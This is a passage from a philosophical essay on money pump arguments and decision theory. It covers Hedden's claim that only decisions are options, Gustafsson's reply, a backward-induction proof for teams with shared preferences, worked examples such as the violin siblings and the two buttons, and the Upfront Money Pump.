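The reason for P1 is that rational people don't do what they rationally ought not to do. If certain preferences make it impossible to avoid doing so, nobody can have them and be fully rational.

The customer with the pies illustrates P2. She ought to accept each swap when the dealer offers it, because she prefers accepting to refusing. But she ought not to accept all three, because throughout the process she would rather refuse all three. She cannot accept each swap without accepting all three, so she is bound to do something she ought not to do.

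This reasoning assumes that "ought" applies to a whole series of actions as well as to each action in it. Hedden denies that it does.

### Only decisions are options

Hedden calls something an option if it is the kind of thing that a person rationally ought, or ought not, to do. He sets three requirements. The person must be able to do it, they must believe that they can do it and that it is fully under their control, and people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

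Suppose a hiker comes to a creek swollen with melted snow. She is able to wade across, and that would be best for her, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Now imagine a double who has the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to get across. If wading across were an option for the hiker but not for her double, we might have to predict that the hiker would wade in and her double would go home, even though they are in the same state of mind.

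Hedden argues that only decisions meet all three requirements, so a person's options at any moment are the decisions they can make then. Someone can decide to refuse three swaps, but refusing three swaps is not an option. It therefore makes no sense to say that anyone rationally ought, or ought not, to perform a series of actions.

To judge whether someone who performed a tragic sequence was irrational, we have to look at each decision. Suppose the nobleman believed at 20 that he could decide about both donations then, but decided only about the first. That was a mistake, because he could have decided to give to the left and never to the right. But suppose he did decide that, and then reconsidered at 60. Both decisions were rational when he made them, and his only error was the false belief that he would stick to the first. Or suppose he never believed that he could control his older self.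 Then donating at 20 was the best he could do, and so was donating at 60. Hedden concludes that P2 is false, because a person can perform a tragic sequence without making an irrational decision.

Hedden still thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, for a reason he adapts from Niko Kolodny. Reasons support a preference for apple pie over blueberry only if there is more reason to want the apple pie. But there cannot be more reason to want apple than blueberry, more to want blueberry than cherry, and more to want cherry than apple. We can therefore tell from the cycle alone that reasons do not support all three preferences. Hedden agrees with defenders of money pumps that the customer is irrational, but he doesn't think her losing 30 cents is evidence of it.

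The comparison with prisoners fits Hedden's view that a person's time-slices relate to one another much as different people do. Lenman notes in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden also holds that every requirement of rationality concerns a single moment.

### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson thinks that the comparison with prisoners fails. He describes the dilemma using four outcomes: A if both players cooperate, A⁻ if both defect, B if only the first player defects, and C if only the second does. The players rank them as follows:

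First player: B ≻ A ≻ A⁻ ≻ C

Second player: C ≻ A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B

Andy and Betty disagree about B and C, and without a disagreement there would be no dilemma. Suppose they both cared only about the total number of years they served. The total is 2 years if both keep quiet, 10 if one informs, and 14 if both do, so each would prefer to keep quiet whatever the other did. If instead they both cared only about Andy's sentence, he would inform, she would keep quiet, and he would go free, as both wanted.

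Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, the time-slices in Gustafsson's money pumps share the same preferences. He adds that they move one after another and know what the earlier ones did, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

Moving in turn wouldn't help the prisoners, because Betty would still want to inform if she knew that Andy had kept quiet. But it can help people who want the same thing. Fullhart describes two surgeons who can save a patient only if both come to the hospital. If only one comes, she dies a crueller death than if neither does. In his version, each is determined to stay at home with a sick child. Suppose instead that both would rather operate, and each stays at home only because he expects the other to. The patient still dies. If one could see the other arrive before deciding, both would come.

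### Why a shared ranking would have to be cyclic

Hedden's tree can be used to test Gustafsson's reply. Suppose that both movers rank the four possible sequences in the same way. Anything that one of them prefers, the other then prefers too, so both have all of these preferences:

- DOWN-DOWN ≻ UP-UP, which both movers had already
- UP-UP ≻ UP-DOWN, from the second mover
- UP-DOWN ≻ DOWN-DOWN, from the first mover

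Together these give

DOWN-DOWN ≻ UP-UP ≻ UP-DOWN ≻ DOWN-DOWN,

which is a cycle. Two movers who share an acyclic ranking of the sequences therefore cannot be in Hedden's tree. If two movers are in it, either they rank the sequences differently or they share a cyclic ranking.

The proof works for any finite number of movers. It starts with everyone going DOWN and switches them to UP one at a time. Each mover prefers their own switch, whatever the others do, so if they share a ranking, they all prefer every switch. But they also all prefer everyone going DOWN to everyone going UP.

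For the customer with the pies, the cycle looks like this:

| Swaps accepted | What she has | What she prefers to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Apple, blueberry, cherry | Accepting the first swap |
| First | Apple, two blueberry, less 10 cents | Accepting the first two |
| First two | Two apple, blueberry, less 20 cents | Accepting all three |
| All three | Apple, blueberry, cherry, less 30 cents | Accepting none |

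### Hedden's cases compared

Hedden describes eight kinds of case, and he thinks they all have essentially the structure of his tree. Five have not come up so far.

In "Scuba or Safari", someone who cannot compare two holidays adds $50 to one and then takes the other. In "Satan's Apple", someone decides separately whether to eat each of infinitely many slices of apple, and goes to hell for eating infinitely many.

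The other three involve principles that philosophers have defended by showing that anyone who violates them can end up in a tragic sequence. Conditionalization is the rule that when you learn E and nothing else, your new degree of belief in H should equal your old degree of belief in H given E. Reflection is the principle that you should defer to the beliefs you expect to have later. The sure-thing principle, in Hedden's version, is that you should prefer A to B exactly when you prefer a lottery with A as a possible prize to the same lottery with B in its place.

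| Source of the tragic sequence | Same ranking of outcomes? | Same beliefs? | Same ranking of plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing politics (the nobleman) | No | Yes | No |
| Time bias (the patient) | No | Yes | No |
| Cyclic preferences (the pies) | Yes, but cyclic | Yes | Yes, but cyclic |
| Incomplete preferences (Scuba or Safari) | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Yes, with gaps |
| Infinitely many choices (Satan's Apple) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
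| Violating conditionalization | Yes | No | No |
| Violating Reflection | Yes | No | No |
| Violating the sure-thing principle | Yes | Yes, except for what later movers learn | Not once they have learnt it |

The comparison with two prisoners suits the nobleman and the patient best, because their time-slices want different things.

The comparison also fits people who violate conditionalization, whose time-slices disagree about what the evidence supports. Suppose that on Monday Emma gives rain a probability of 0.6 conditional on the barometer falling overnight. It falls, and on Tuesday she gives rain a probability of 0.4, although she has learnt nothing else. A bookmaker can treat her time-slices as he treated Carla and David. On Monday he charges her $5.50 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, refundable if the barometer doesn't fall. If it falls, he charges her another $5.50 on Tuesday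 for a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry. She has then paid $11 for tickets that return $10 whether or not it rains, so she loses $1.

So far she loses only if the barometer falls, but a side bet can make the loss certain. If she thinks on Monday that the barometer is as likely to fall as not, she will pay 29 cents for a ticket that pays 60 cents if it falls. She now loses 69 cents if it falls and 29 cents if it doesn't. Knowing all this in advance wouldn't help her, because on Monday she wants the rain ticket whether or not she will buy the dry one. Hedden credits David Lewis with the general argument that a clever bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone who violates conditionalization.

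The movers in Scuba or Safari and Satan's Apple share a ranking with no cycle in it, and the proof doesn't rule these cases out. Satan's Apple has infinitely many movers, so switching them one at a time never gets to everyone. In Scuba or Safari, only the first mover has to act differently for the person to do better. Someone who put $50 with the scuba trip and then took the safari would rather have put the $50 with the safari and taken that. This is a bigger difference from the other cases than the slight one Hedden describes, which is that the person merely lacks a preference against each choice.

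### The same attitude to every gamble

People can have the same attitude to every gamble and still disagree about plans. *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* (Stefánsson 2020) uses the economist Paul Samuelson's story of a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such gambles together. The hundred gambles have an average total gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of an overall loss.

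Suppose someone offers a decision maker a hundred gambles one at a time, and he sees the result of each before the next offer. Stefánsson assumes that the decision maker would refuse a single gamble however much he had won or lost so far. So he will refuse the hundredth. When he considers the ninety-ninth, he knows he won't accept another after it, so he refuses that too. The same reasoning applies back to the first gamble, and he accepts none, although he would rather accept all hundred than none.

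Stefánsson says that the colleague's later time-slices have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson's proof doesn't apply to the colleague, even though his attitude to gambles never changes and his time-slices move in turn with full information. This is because his time-slices rank plans differently. Before any of the gambles are settled, he would rather accept all hundred than accept ninety-nine and refuse the last, but after ninety-nine results he would rather refuse the last. So when Gustafsson speaks of time-slices with the same preferences, he has to mean that they rank plans alike, not just that they have the same attitude to each gamble.

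### What the proof does for each side

The proof weakens Hedden's comparison between money pumps and prisoner's dilemmas. Andy and Betty lose because they want different things, and we can explain their loss without criticising what either of them wants. Suppose instead that three friends share the customer's ranking of pies and each answer one of the dealer's offers on her behalf. Like her, they accept all three swaps and lose 30 cents of her money, although they don't disagree about anything. Their inability to bind one another doesn't fully explain this loss, because three friends with a shared acyclic ranking couldn't bind one another either, yet they would never all prefer their own swap in this way.

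Gustafsson considers a related objection, that the victim could not get the better result because they could not make their later self cooperate. He replies that the money pump argument is an objection to the structure of the victim's preferences, not to their first choice, which may well be rational given those preferences. The victim cannot get the better result because their preferences are cyclic.

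But the proof doesn't rescue the No Way Out Argument. If Hedden is right that a series of actions is never an option, that is true whether or not the time-slices agree. The proof traces the loss to a cycle, but it doesn't show that the cycle is irrational. Stefánsson doesn't draw that conclusion, since he thinks the mere possibility of a money pump gives nobody a reason to change their cyclic preferences.

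Hedden also warns that an attitude can be harmful without being irrational. An inflated opinion of one's own talents tends to make people happier and more successful, but that doesn't make an accurate opinion irrational. This is a fair warning, but an accurate opinion does harm through its effects on mood and motivation, while cyclic preferences cost the customer money when she simply acts on them, knowing everything relevant. That seems a better reason to suspect that the preferences are irrational, though it falls short of proof.

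### Whether self-defeat refutes a theory

One theory holds that people should always act to satisfy their present preferences. The nobleman follows this theory at 20 and at 60, but at both ages he prefers what would have happened if he had followed it at neither. Many philosophers reject theories that are self-defeating in this way as inconsistent. Fullhart thinks this is a mistake.

Fullhart treats the charge of inconsistency as a version of the No Way Out Argument. He prefers not to rely on Hedden's reply because it depends on a contentious view of options. Most people assume that ordinary actions, and not only decisions, can be options. Fullhart is prepared to grant P2 and rejects P1 instead. Andy should inform, taking Betty's choice as given, but if the alternatives are that both inform or both keep quiet, they should keep quiet. These claims are consistent because they concern different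 sets of alternatives.

But Andy cannot act on both answers. Fullhart calls the view from a single choice the Act Perspective and the view across all the choices the Pattern Perspective, and argues that people should follow the Act Perspective. He imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship that tracks and shocks them through bracelets they wear. One afternoon the bracelets stop working for a few minutes, which leaves no time to talk. If everyone took them off and revolted, the regime would fall, but if anyone holds back, those who revolted face torture and execution. The best pattern is for everyone to revolt, but each citizen can be sure that somebody will lose their nerve, so each should keep the bracelet on. Following the Pattern Perspective would mean ignoring what they know about the others.

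Fullhart also discusses Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who is attached to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000. The extra pain is so slight that he always prefers to go up, but at 1,000 he would give back all the money to return to 0. Some philosophers think he should make a plan and stick to it. Fullhart replies that no plan will satisfy him, because wherever he plans to stop, he would rather stop one setting higher, and at the top he would rather have stayed at 0.

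This brings out another difference from the prisoners. Andy and Betty could both keep quiet, and there is no alternative they would both prefer. The self-torturer's time-slices agree about everything, but whatever they do, they would all prefer some alternative. So even if Fullhart is right that we shouldn't reject a theory for being self-defeating, Gustafsson can still say that the preferences are at fault.

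### Why some losses look foolish

Podgorski observes in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that we ordinarily criticise people for how they form and revise their attitudes over time, as well as for the attitudes they have at one moment. If Hedden is right that only momentary decisions can be irrational, it is puzzling that some series of choices look so foolish. Doody (2019) offers an explanation in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*.

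He compares contestants on two game shows. Each puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then chooses a box to take home. The first contestant knows that one box contains a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in the beach box. Moments later she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. The second contestant wants a ranch holiday more than a cruise, and the audience knows there is a five in six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B. She puts the voucher in B, learns that the ranch holiday is in A, and takes A.

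Both contestants could have had the holiday they chose and the voucher too. Both chose reasonably at each step, provided the first contestant thought she was more likely to keep her preference than change it. But only the first contestant seems irrational.

Doody's explanation is that people depend on cooperating with others, and so have come to want to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday and the voucher. By not doing so, she acted against a desire she had at that moment. The second contestant had nothing to gain by taking the other box, because everyone could see that her bet had failed.

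A simpler explanation is that the first contestant's preferences changed and the second's didn't. But Doody also discusses Sartre's student, who joins the army to fight the Nazis and then goes home after basic training to look after his mother. His preferences change too, yet he seems much less foolish. Doody attributes the difference to the higher stakes, the longer time between the decisions, and the way such decisions can change who someone is.

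Doody's account has more difficulty with an alien who doesn't care what anyone thinks. If the alien behaved like the first contestant, it would also look irrational, even though it would have no such desire to act against. Doody replies that we call people irrational partly to pressure them to be predictable, so our intuitions may be unreliable about creatures outside our social world. This may be true, but it makes the account hard to test, because any intuition that doesn't fit could be dismissed in the same way.

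Even if Doody is right, he explains only why certain series of choices look foolish. He leaves open whether some combinations of attitudes are irrational in themselves, as Gustafsson says cyclic preferences are.

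## When shared preferences protect against exploitation

Gustafsson expects time-slices to coordinate easily if they share preferences, move in turn and know what the earlier ones did. This is close to a theorem for movers who maximise expected utility, but the theorem also requires them to share beliefs and trust one another's later choices. People who have the same preferences may still pay a dealer for something they could have had for free if they can't see each other's moves.

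### The result

Suppose that a decision tree and its movers meet these conditions:

- The tree is finite.
- All movers have the same utility function and rank prospects by expected utility.
- They start with the same probabilities and update them by conditionalization.
- Each mover knows the whole tree and sees everything that happened before their turn, including earlier choices.
- Each mover expects the later movers to choose rationally.

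Then movers who use backward induction carry out a plan that has the highest expected utility at the start.

No dealer can exploit decision makers who share the same preferences and follow the plan with the highest expected utility. Suppose that refusing all the dealer's offers would leave them with A, and some other plan with A⁻, which is A minus a fee. A⁻ has a lower expected utility than A, so they don't follow the plan that leads to it. They may still buy from the dealer, but only if they expect to do at least as well as they would by refusing everything.

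In a common-interest game, all players get the same payoff. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, call the players a team if they agree on preferences and probabilities but make different decisions. A team shares information completely if each member knows what the earlier members chose and everything they knew when choosing.

### The proof

Let V(*n*) be the highest expected utility that any plan can achieve from node *n* onwards, given what has happened so far. The claim is that backward induction achieves V(*n*) at every node. The proof is by induction on the length of the tree, meaning the largest number of choice and chance nodes on any path through it.

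A tree of length 0 is a single outcome. There is nothing to choose, so the claim is true.

Now suppose that the claim is true for all trees of length *k* or less, and take a tree of length *k* + 1. Its first node is either a chance node or a choice node.

If it is a chance node, the movers learn which of the events E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>m</sub> has happened. A plan *s* for the whole tree consists of a plan *s*<sub>j</sub> for each event E<sub>j</sub>. By the law of total expectation,

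EU(*s*) = Σ *p*(E<sub>j</sub>) EU(*s*<sub>j</sub> | E<sub>j</sub>).

The movers can plan what to do after each event independently of what they plan to do after the others. So the sum is highest when each EU(*s*<sub>j</sub> | E<sub>j</sub>) is as high as possible. The tree after each event has length *k* or less, so backward induction achieves the highest value there, and therefore in the whole tree.

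If the first node is a choice node, each option leads to a tree of length *k* or less. Whichever option is taken, the later movers will achieve the highest expected utility still possible. The first mover predicts this and picks the option that leads to the highest expected utility. No plan can do better, because every plan starts with one of these options.

The claim is therefore true for trees of length *k* + 1, and so for all finite trees.

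The step for chance nodes relies on the movers sharing beliefs. The first mover wants each later mover to maximise expected utility given E<sub>j</sub>, using the first mover's probabilities. A later mover who updates the same probabilities by conditionalization does this. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses the same formula to explain why one person who maximises expected utility will still favour their original plan later.

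If a later mover is indifferent between two options, the earlier movers would be too, so the later mover can take either one without harming them.

### Three siblings and a violin

Frank, Grace and Henry have inherited a violin. They care only about how much money it brings into their joint account, and they rank prospects by the expected amount. All three think there is a 0.4 probability that the violin is a valuable Italian one and a 0.6 probability that it is a copy.

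On Monday, Frank can sell the violin to a dealer for $500 or have an expert examine it for free. If he chooses the expert, Grace reads the report on Tuesday. She can sell the violin privately, for $900 if it is Italian and $300 if it is a copy, or send it to auction. If she chooses the auction, Henry hears the top bid on Wednesday. He can accept the bid, or withdraw the violin and sell it to a shop. For an Italian violin, the top bid is equally likely to be $1,400 or $600, and the shop pays $800. For a copy, the top bid is equally likely to be $350 or $150, and the shop pays $200.

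| Mover | What they know | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | Italian, bid of $1,400 | Bid $1,400, shop $800 | Bid |
| Henry | Italian, bid of $600 | Bid $600, shop $800 | Shop |
| Henry | Copy, bid of $350 | Bid $350, shop $200 | Bid |
| Henry | Copy, bid of $150 | Bid $150, shop $200 | Shop |
| Grace | Italian | Private sale $900, auction ½ × $1,400 + ½ × $800 = $1,100 | Auction |
| Grace | Copy | Private sale $300, auction ½ × $350 + ½ × $200 = $275 | Private sale |
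| Frank | Neither report nor bid | Dealer $500, expert 0.4 × $1,100 + 0.6 × $300 = $620 | Expert |

The siblings have 26 possible plans. Frank can sell to the dealer, or call the expert and combine any of five ways of handling an Italian violin with any of five ways of handling a copy. No plan has an expected value above $620, and the siblings found the best one without comparing all 26.

Suppose the dealer now offers Frank a $20 contract that would bind Grace and Henry to this plan. Frank refuses, because they will follow the plan anyway. If Grace instead hated auctions and would always sell privately, Frank would expect only 0.4 × $900 + 0.6 × $300 = $540, and he would pay up to $80 to bind her. Like Anna and Nora, he would benefit from commitment because a later decision maker had different preferences.

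Frank might also buy the contract if he didn't trust Henry and wrongly believed that he would accept any bid. Frank would then expect an Italian violin to bring in $1,000 at auction, and the plan to bring in 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.6 × $300 = $580. With the contract he expects $620 − $20 = $600, so he signs. Henry would have followed the plan anyway, so Frank has paid $20 for nothing. The dealer can profit this way without knowing any better than Frank what Henry would have done.

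Movers need to trust one another at nodes that the best plan might reach, but not elsewhere, because expecting mistakes elsewhere only makes the alternatives look worse. Gustafsson relies on a weaker assumption, which covers only nodes that people can reach without choosing irrationally. That wouldn't be enough to protect the siblings. Suppose Frank expects Grace and Henry to give the violin away if he calls the expert without a contract. Calling without one would then be irrational for him, so Grace and Henry would get their turns only after an irrational choice. The weaker assumption therefore doesn't rule out Frank's expectation, and he pays for the contract.

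### Two buttons

Iris and Jack sit in separate rooms, and each must press a button marked High or Low. A sponsor then pays money into a fund that they share with Kate. All three care only about the size of the fund.

| | Jack presses High | Jack presses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Iris presses High** | $10 | $0 |
| **Iris presses Low** | $0 | $5 |

Both pressing High and both pressing Low are Nash equilibria, which means that in either case neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The fund gets $5 if both press Low and nothing if they press different buttons. If Iris thinks that Jack will press High with probability *p*, she expects the fund to get 10*p* dollars if she presses High and 5(1 − *p*) dollars if she presses Low. She should press High only if *p* is at least 1/3.

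Gold and Sugden (2007) argue in *Theories of Team Agency* that Iris and Jack cannot conclude from standard game theory that they should press High. Even if they know that they are both rational, and know that they both know it, they can infer only that each will do what is best given what they expect the other to do. Both will press High if each expects the other to, but the same is true of Low.

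Suppose that Iris and Jack have always pressed Low, and that all three expect them to do so again. A dealer explains the game to everyone and offers to press both buttons for $1, and Kate must accept or refuse. If she accepts, he will press High twice, and the fund will gain $9 after his fee. If she refuses, she expects it to gain $5. She accepts, and Iris and Jack would have advised her to. The three therefore pay $1 for the $10 they could have had for free if Kate had refused and Iris and Jack had both pressed High.

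The three have the same preferences and beliefs, and they predict each other correctly. The dealer can still exploit them because Jack can't see what Iris does.

It matters that the dealer asks Kate rather than Iris. If he asked Iris and she refused, Jack could reason that she couldn't be planning to press Low, since she had turned down $9 and Low would bring in at most $5. Jack would then press High, and Iris would refuse if she foresaw this. But Jack could also treat her refusal as a mistake and still expect her to press Low.

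Now suppose Jack sees which button Iris presses before he presses his own. If she presses High, he can get $10 for the fund by pressing High or nothing by pressing Low, so he presses High. If she presses Low, he presses Low and the fund gets $5. Iris predicts this and presses High. Kate predicts that the fund will get $10 and turns the dealer away.

There is still a Nash equilibrium in which Jack plans to press Low whatever Iris does, so she presses Low. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because Jack would have no reason to carry out his plan if Iris pressed High. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), backward induction finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria in games of this kind. These are the equilibria in which every player's plan would be best for them at every node, including nodes they never reach.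 The proof above shows that when movers share preferences and beliefs, every subgame perfect equilibrium is also a best plan.

### Plans that no single member can improve

Economists use team theory to study people who share a goal but not their information. *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000) traces the theory to work that Jacob Marschak published in 1955. Roy Radner later proved some of its main results.

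Let U(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>N</sub>) be the expected utility to the team if member 1 follows plan *s*<sub>1</sub>, member 2 follows *s*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. A joint plan is optimal if

U(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>N</sub>) ≥ U(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>N</sub>) for all joint plans (*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>N</sub>).

It is person-by-person optimal if, for every member *i* and every plan *t*<sub>i</sub> that *i* could follow instead,

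U(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>i</sub>, …, *s*<sub>N</sub>) ≥ U(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>i</sub>, …, *s*<sub>N</sub>).

Every optimal joint plan is person-by-person optimal, since if no change can improve the plan, no change by a single member can. The reverse isn't true, because both members pressing Low is person-by-person optimal but not an optimal joint plan.

Detwarasiti and Shachter adapt an example from Marschak and Radner about a shipyard with two docks, one of them old and inefficient. A West manager and an East manager each have to accept or reject an order for a ship. With the docks as they are, a high price in the West and a low price in the East lead to these profits:

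| | East accepts | East rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **West accepts** | −3 | 11 |
| **West rejects** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose both managers know the prices, and each expects West to reject and East to accept. The firm makes a profit of 1. If West alone changed her mind, the firm would lose 3, and if East alone changed hers, it would make nothing. But if both changed their minds, it would make 11. A consultant could charge them 9 to arrange this, and they would be glad to pay. They wouldn't need the consultant if the East manager could see West's decision before making her own. East would reject the order whenever West had accepted, so West would accept.

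In the original story, neither manager knows the other's price, which causes a different kind of loss. When both prices are high, the firm makes 19 if only East accepts and 15 if both do, so West should reject her order, but she should accept it if East's price is low. No joint plan lets West choose correctly every time, so the managers might pay a messenger to tell her East's price. The messenger wouldn't be exploiting them, because they had no free way to get this information.

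Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimal plan must be the best one. Roughly, the members choose from a continuous range, such as how many hours to work, and the team's payoff is smooth and shaped like a hill with a single summit. At any point below the summit, at least one member can raise the payoff by changing only their own choice. But Iris and Jack have only two buttons each, so they can't move gradually from Low to High, and if one of them switches alone, the fund gets nothing.

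Smoothness matters too. Suppose two people each raise one end of a banner and care only about the height of the lower end. If both ends are at three feet, neither person can improve the outcome alone, although both would like the banner to be higher.

Shared preferences still make it easier to carry out the best plan. Chu and Halpern (2018) point out in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* that the best joint plan in a common-interest game is always a Nash equilibrium. Iris and Jack would both keep an agreement to press High, unlike the two prisoners, who would each break an agreement to keep quiet. The economists Pratt and Zeckhauser describe teams in which a central authority tells each member what to do based on what they know, and the members obey because they share the team's goal. If Kate could tell Iris and Jack to press High, and each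 knew that the other had heard her, they wouldn't need the dealer.

However, finding the best plan can be difficult. Chu and Halpern prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a team can reach a given expected payoff, even if there are only two players who each move once after a chance event. No fast general method is known for NP-complete problems. Their proof uses games in which two players can play perfectly only by solving a logic puzzle that each of them sees only part of. If both players know everything that has happened, the time needed to find the best plan grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. So movers who can see what has happened can more easily find the best plan and coordinate on it.

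### Asking what "we" should do

Gold and Sugden report that in experiments with choices like the two buttons, the overwhelming majority of people choose High, even when the options have neutral labels. They explain this using team reasoning, a theory that Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed in different versions. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" and then does their part, whereas someone who reasons as an individual asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what they expect others to do.

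In Gold and Sugden's basic version, Iris reasons from the following premises:

1. I am a member of the group consisting of Jack and me.
2. It is common knowledge between us that we both identify with this group, meaning that we think of it as a single agent.
3. It is common knowledge that we both want the fund to get as much money as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that both pressing High is the only best combination.

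She concludes that she should press High. Unlike the conclusion she would reach as an individual, this one doesn't begin "if Jack presses High".

Shared preferences are not enough without the second premise. Gold and Sugden show this using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 10 while the other gets 0. Suppose that both players now care only about their average payoff, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one does. They no longer disagree about anything, but each should still defect if they expect the other to. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but it puts them in the same position as Iris and Jack.

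Bacharach thought that whether people reason as a team depends on how they happen to see the situation, much as people can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Suppose that Iris and Jack each have an independent probability ω of thinking in terms of "we", and that otherwise they press Low out of habit. If they both plan to press High whenever they think as a team, the fund can expect

10ω² + 5(1 − ω)².

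ω must be above 2/3 for this to be more than the $5 they would get by always pressing Low. If ω is 0.8, they should plan to press High, but they can expect only $6.60, so Kate should still accept the dealer's $9. She should refuse only if ω is above about 0.95. At lower values, the dealer's fee buys some protection against a real risk that one of them will press Low.

In Sugden's version, people commit to team reasoning only if they have reason to believe others have done the same. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. Iris and Jack might both be willing to reason as a team, but their history of pressing Low gives neither much reason to think the other is.

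Bacharach argued that people who identify with a group and share its goal act rationally when they do their part. He didn't claim that people ought to identify with any particular group. If he is right, Iris and Jack could press Low without making a mistake in their reasoning. Team reasoning explains how people like them usually avoid the dealer's fee, but it doesn't extend the theorem to movers who can't see each other's choices.

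### How far coordination is easy

Gustafsson's remark is true of expected utility maximisers who share utilities and probabilities, provided they also trust one another to choose rationally later. His time-slices know what the earlier ones chose, just as Jack does when he can see Iris's button. Someone who forgets their earlier choices may lose this advantage. Detwarasiti and Shachter treat a team that doesn't share all its information as one person with an imperfect memory.

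One person may also find it easier than several people to ask what "we" should do. Gold and Sugden note that when a group has only one member, team reasoning is just ordinary individual reasoning. Someone who thinks of their past and future selves as a single agent would press High both today and tomorrow, even if they expected to forget today's choice. But Hedden can't assume that people think this way, because he treats time-slices much like different people.

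Gustafsson is right that his money pumps don't depend on the kind of coordination failure that costs Iris and Jack their dollar, since the mover at every node knows what has happened and correctly predicts what will happen next. But sharing preferences doesn't guarantee that the movers are protected, because the proof also makes assumptions about those preferences. At a choice node, the mover must have an option that is at least as good as every other, and there may be none if the preferences are cyclic or incomplete. At a chance node, the best plan for the whole tree must consist of the best plans for each event. Expected utility theory guarantees this, but some other attitudes to risk and ambiguity do not.

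## Cyclic preferences held by every mover

The dean's standard pump failed because the candidate could foresee where the swaps would lead and stop in time. The dean can still profit if he changes the order of his offers. Suppose again that the candidate answers the first offer, a sister answers the second and a brother answers the third, and that all three have the same cyclic preferences:

A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

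As before, A is the full professorship, B the associate professorship and C the assistant professorship. A⁻ is A with $20 paid to the dean. The candidate starts with A, and all three people know the whole tree.

### Paying the dean to go away

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) calls the following scheme the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first asks the candidate for $20 and promises to go away if he gets it. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the sister a free swap of A for B. If she refuses too, he offers the brother a free swap of A for C. The offers end as soon as someone accepts one, and if nobody does, the candidate keeps A without paying.

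| Mover | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |
| Sister | B | C, because the brother will accept | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| Candidate | A⁻ | B, because the sister will accept | Accept, since A⁻ ≻ B |

So the candidate pays $20 for a contract they already had. All three would rather have A than A⁻, and they would have kept A if everyone had refused. But the candidate can't keep A by refusing, because the sister would then swap it for B.

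Anna paid the dealer $8 for a similar reason, to stop Ben from swapping her painting. But Ben preferred the other painting, whereas the sister agrees with the candidate that A is better than B. She would give up A only because the brother would otherwise swap it for C, since he, like the other two, prefers C to A. The candidate would make the same choice in either sibling's place.

### A dean who repeats his offers

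Rabinowicz had already found a pump that works against people with foresight. The dean goes back to his original swaps, but if someone refuses one, he makes the same offer again at the next stage. At each of the three stages, he offers C to whoever holds A, B to whoever holds C, and A⁻ to whoever holds B.

| Mover | Contract held | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | B | A⁻ | B |
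| Brother | C | B | C |
| Brother | A | C | A |
| Sister | C | A⁻ | B |
| Sister | A | B | C |
| Candidate | A | A⁻ | B |

In every row, the mover prefers what accepting leads to. They therefore make all three swaps and end up with A⁻.

Rabinowicz proves that the pump works for cycles of any length and any number of stages, even if every swap costs something, as long as the fees are too small to reverse any preference. Suppose people will accept every offer at the last *m* stages. Someone who accepts an offer just before those stages will make *m* + 1 more swaps, while someone who refuses will make *m*. Accepting takes them one step further round the cycle, and they prefer each step to the one before. So they accept at this stage too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first stage.

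### Trust after a mistake

The sister can hold A in this pump only if the candidate has refused the first offer, which is irrational by backward induction. If one person answered all three offers, they might reasonably doubt, after making that mistake, that they would answer the next offer rationally.

Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if they accept the first swap, they will foolishly refuse the other two and be left with C. If they refuse it, they expect to accept the next two and get B. They prefer B to C, so they should refuse the first swap. Since accepting it would be a mistake, the candidate expects to behave foolishly only after a mistake. These expectations are consistent, and the dean gets nothing.

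Rabinowicz suggests that someone with a firm belief in their own rationality could dismiss a few past errors as isolated. Dougherty replies that someone who still holds A at the third stage must have made two mistakes in a row, which would be quite a coincidence if both were isolated. Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking this problem, but the remark he quotes is about the standard pump, and it is correct there.

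The objection is weaker when three people answer the offers. A mistake by the candidate gives the sister no reason to distrust the brother, unless the siblings tend to make mistakes for the same reasons. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz worry that irrational choices might become a bad habit, but the brother needn't pick up the candidate's habits. So a dean who repeats his offers may find three siblings easier to exploit than one person.

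The Upfront Money Pump avoids the objection even for one person. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call its decision tree BI-terminating, which means that no more choices follow once a mover makes the choice that backward induction recommends. For such a tree, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz only need to assume that movers are rational, and trust one another to be rational, at nodes that can be reached without an irrational choice.

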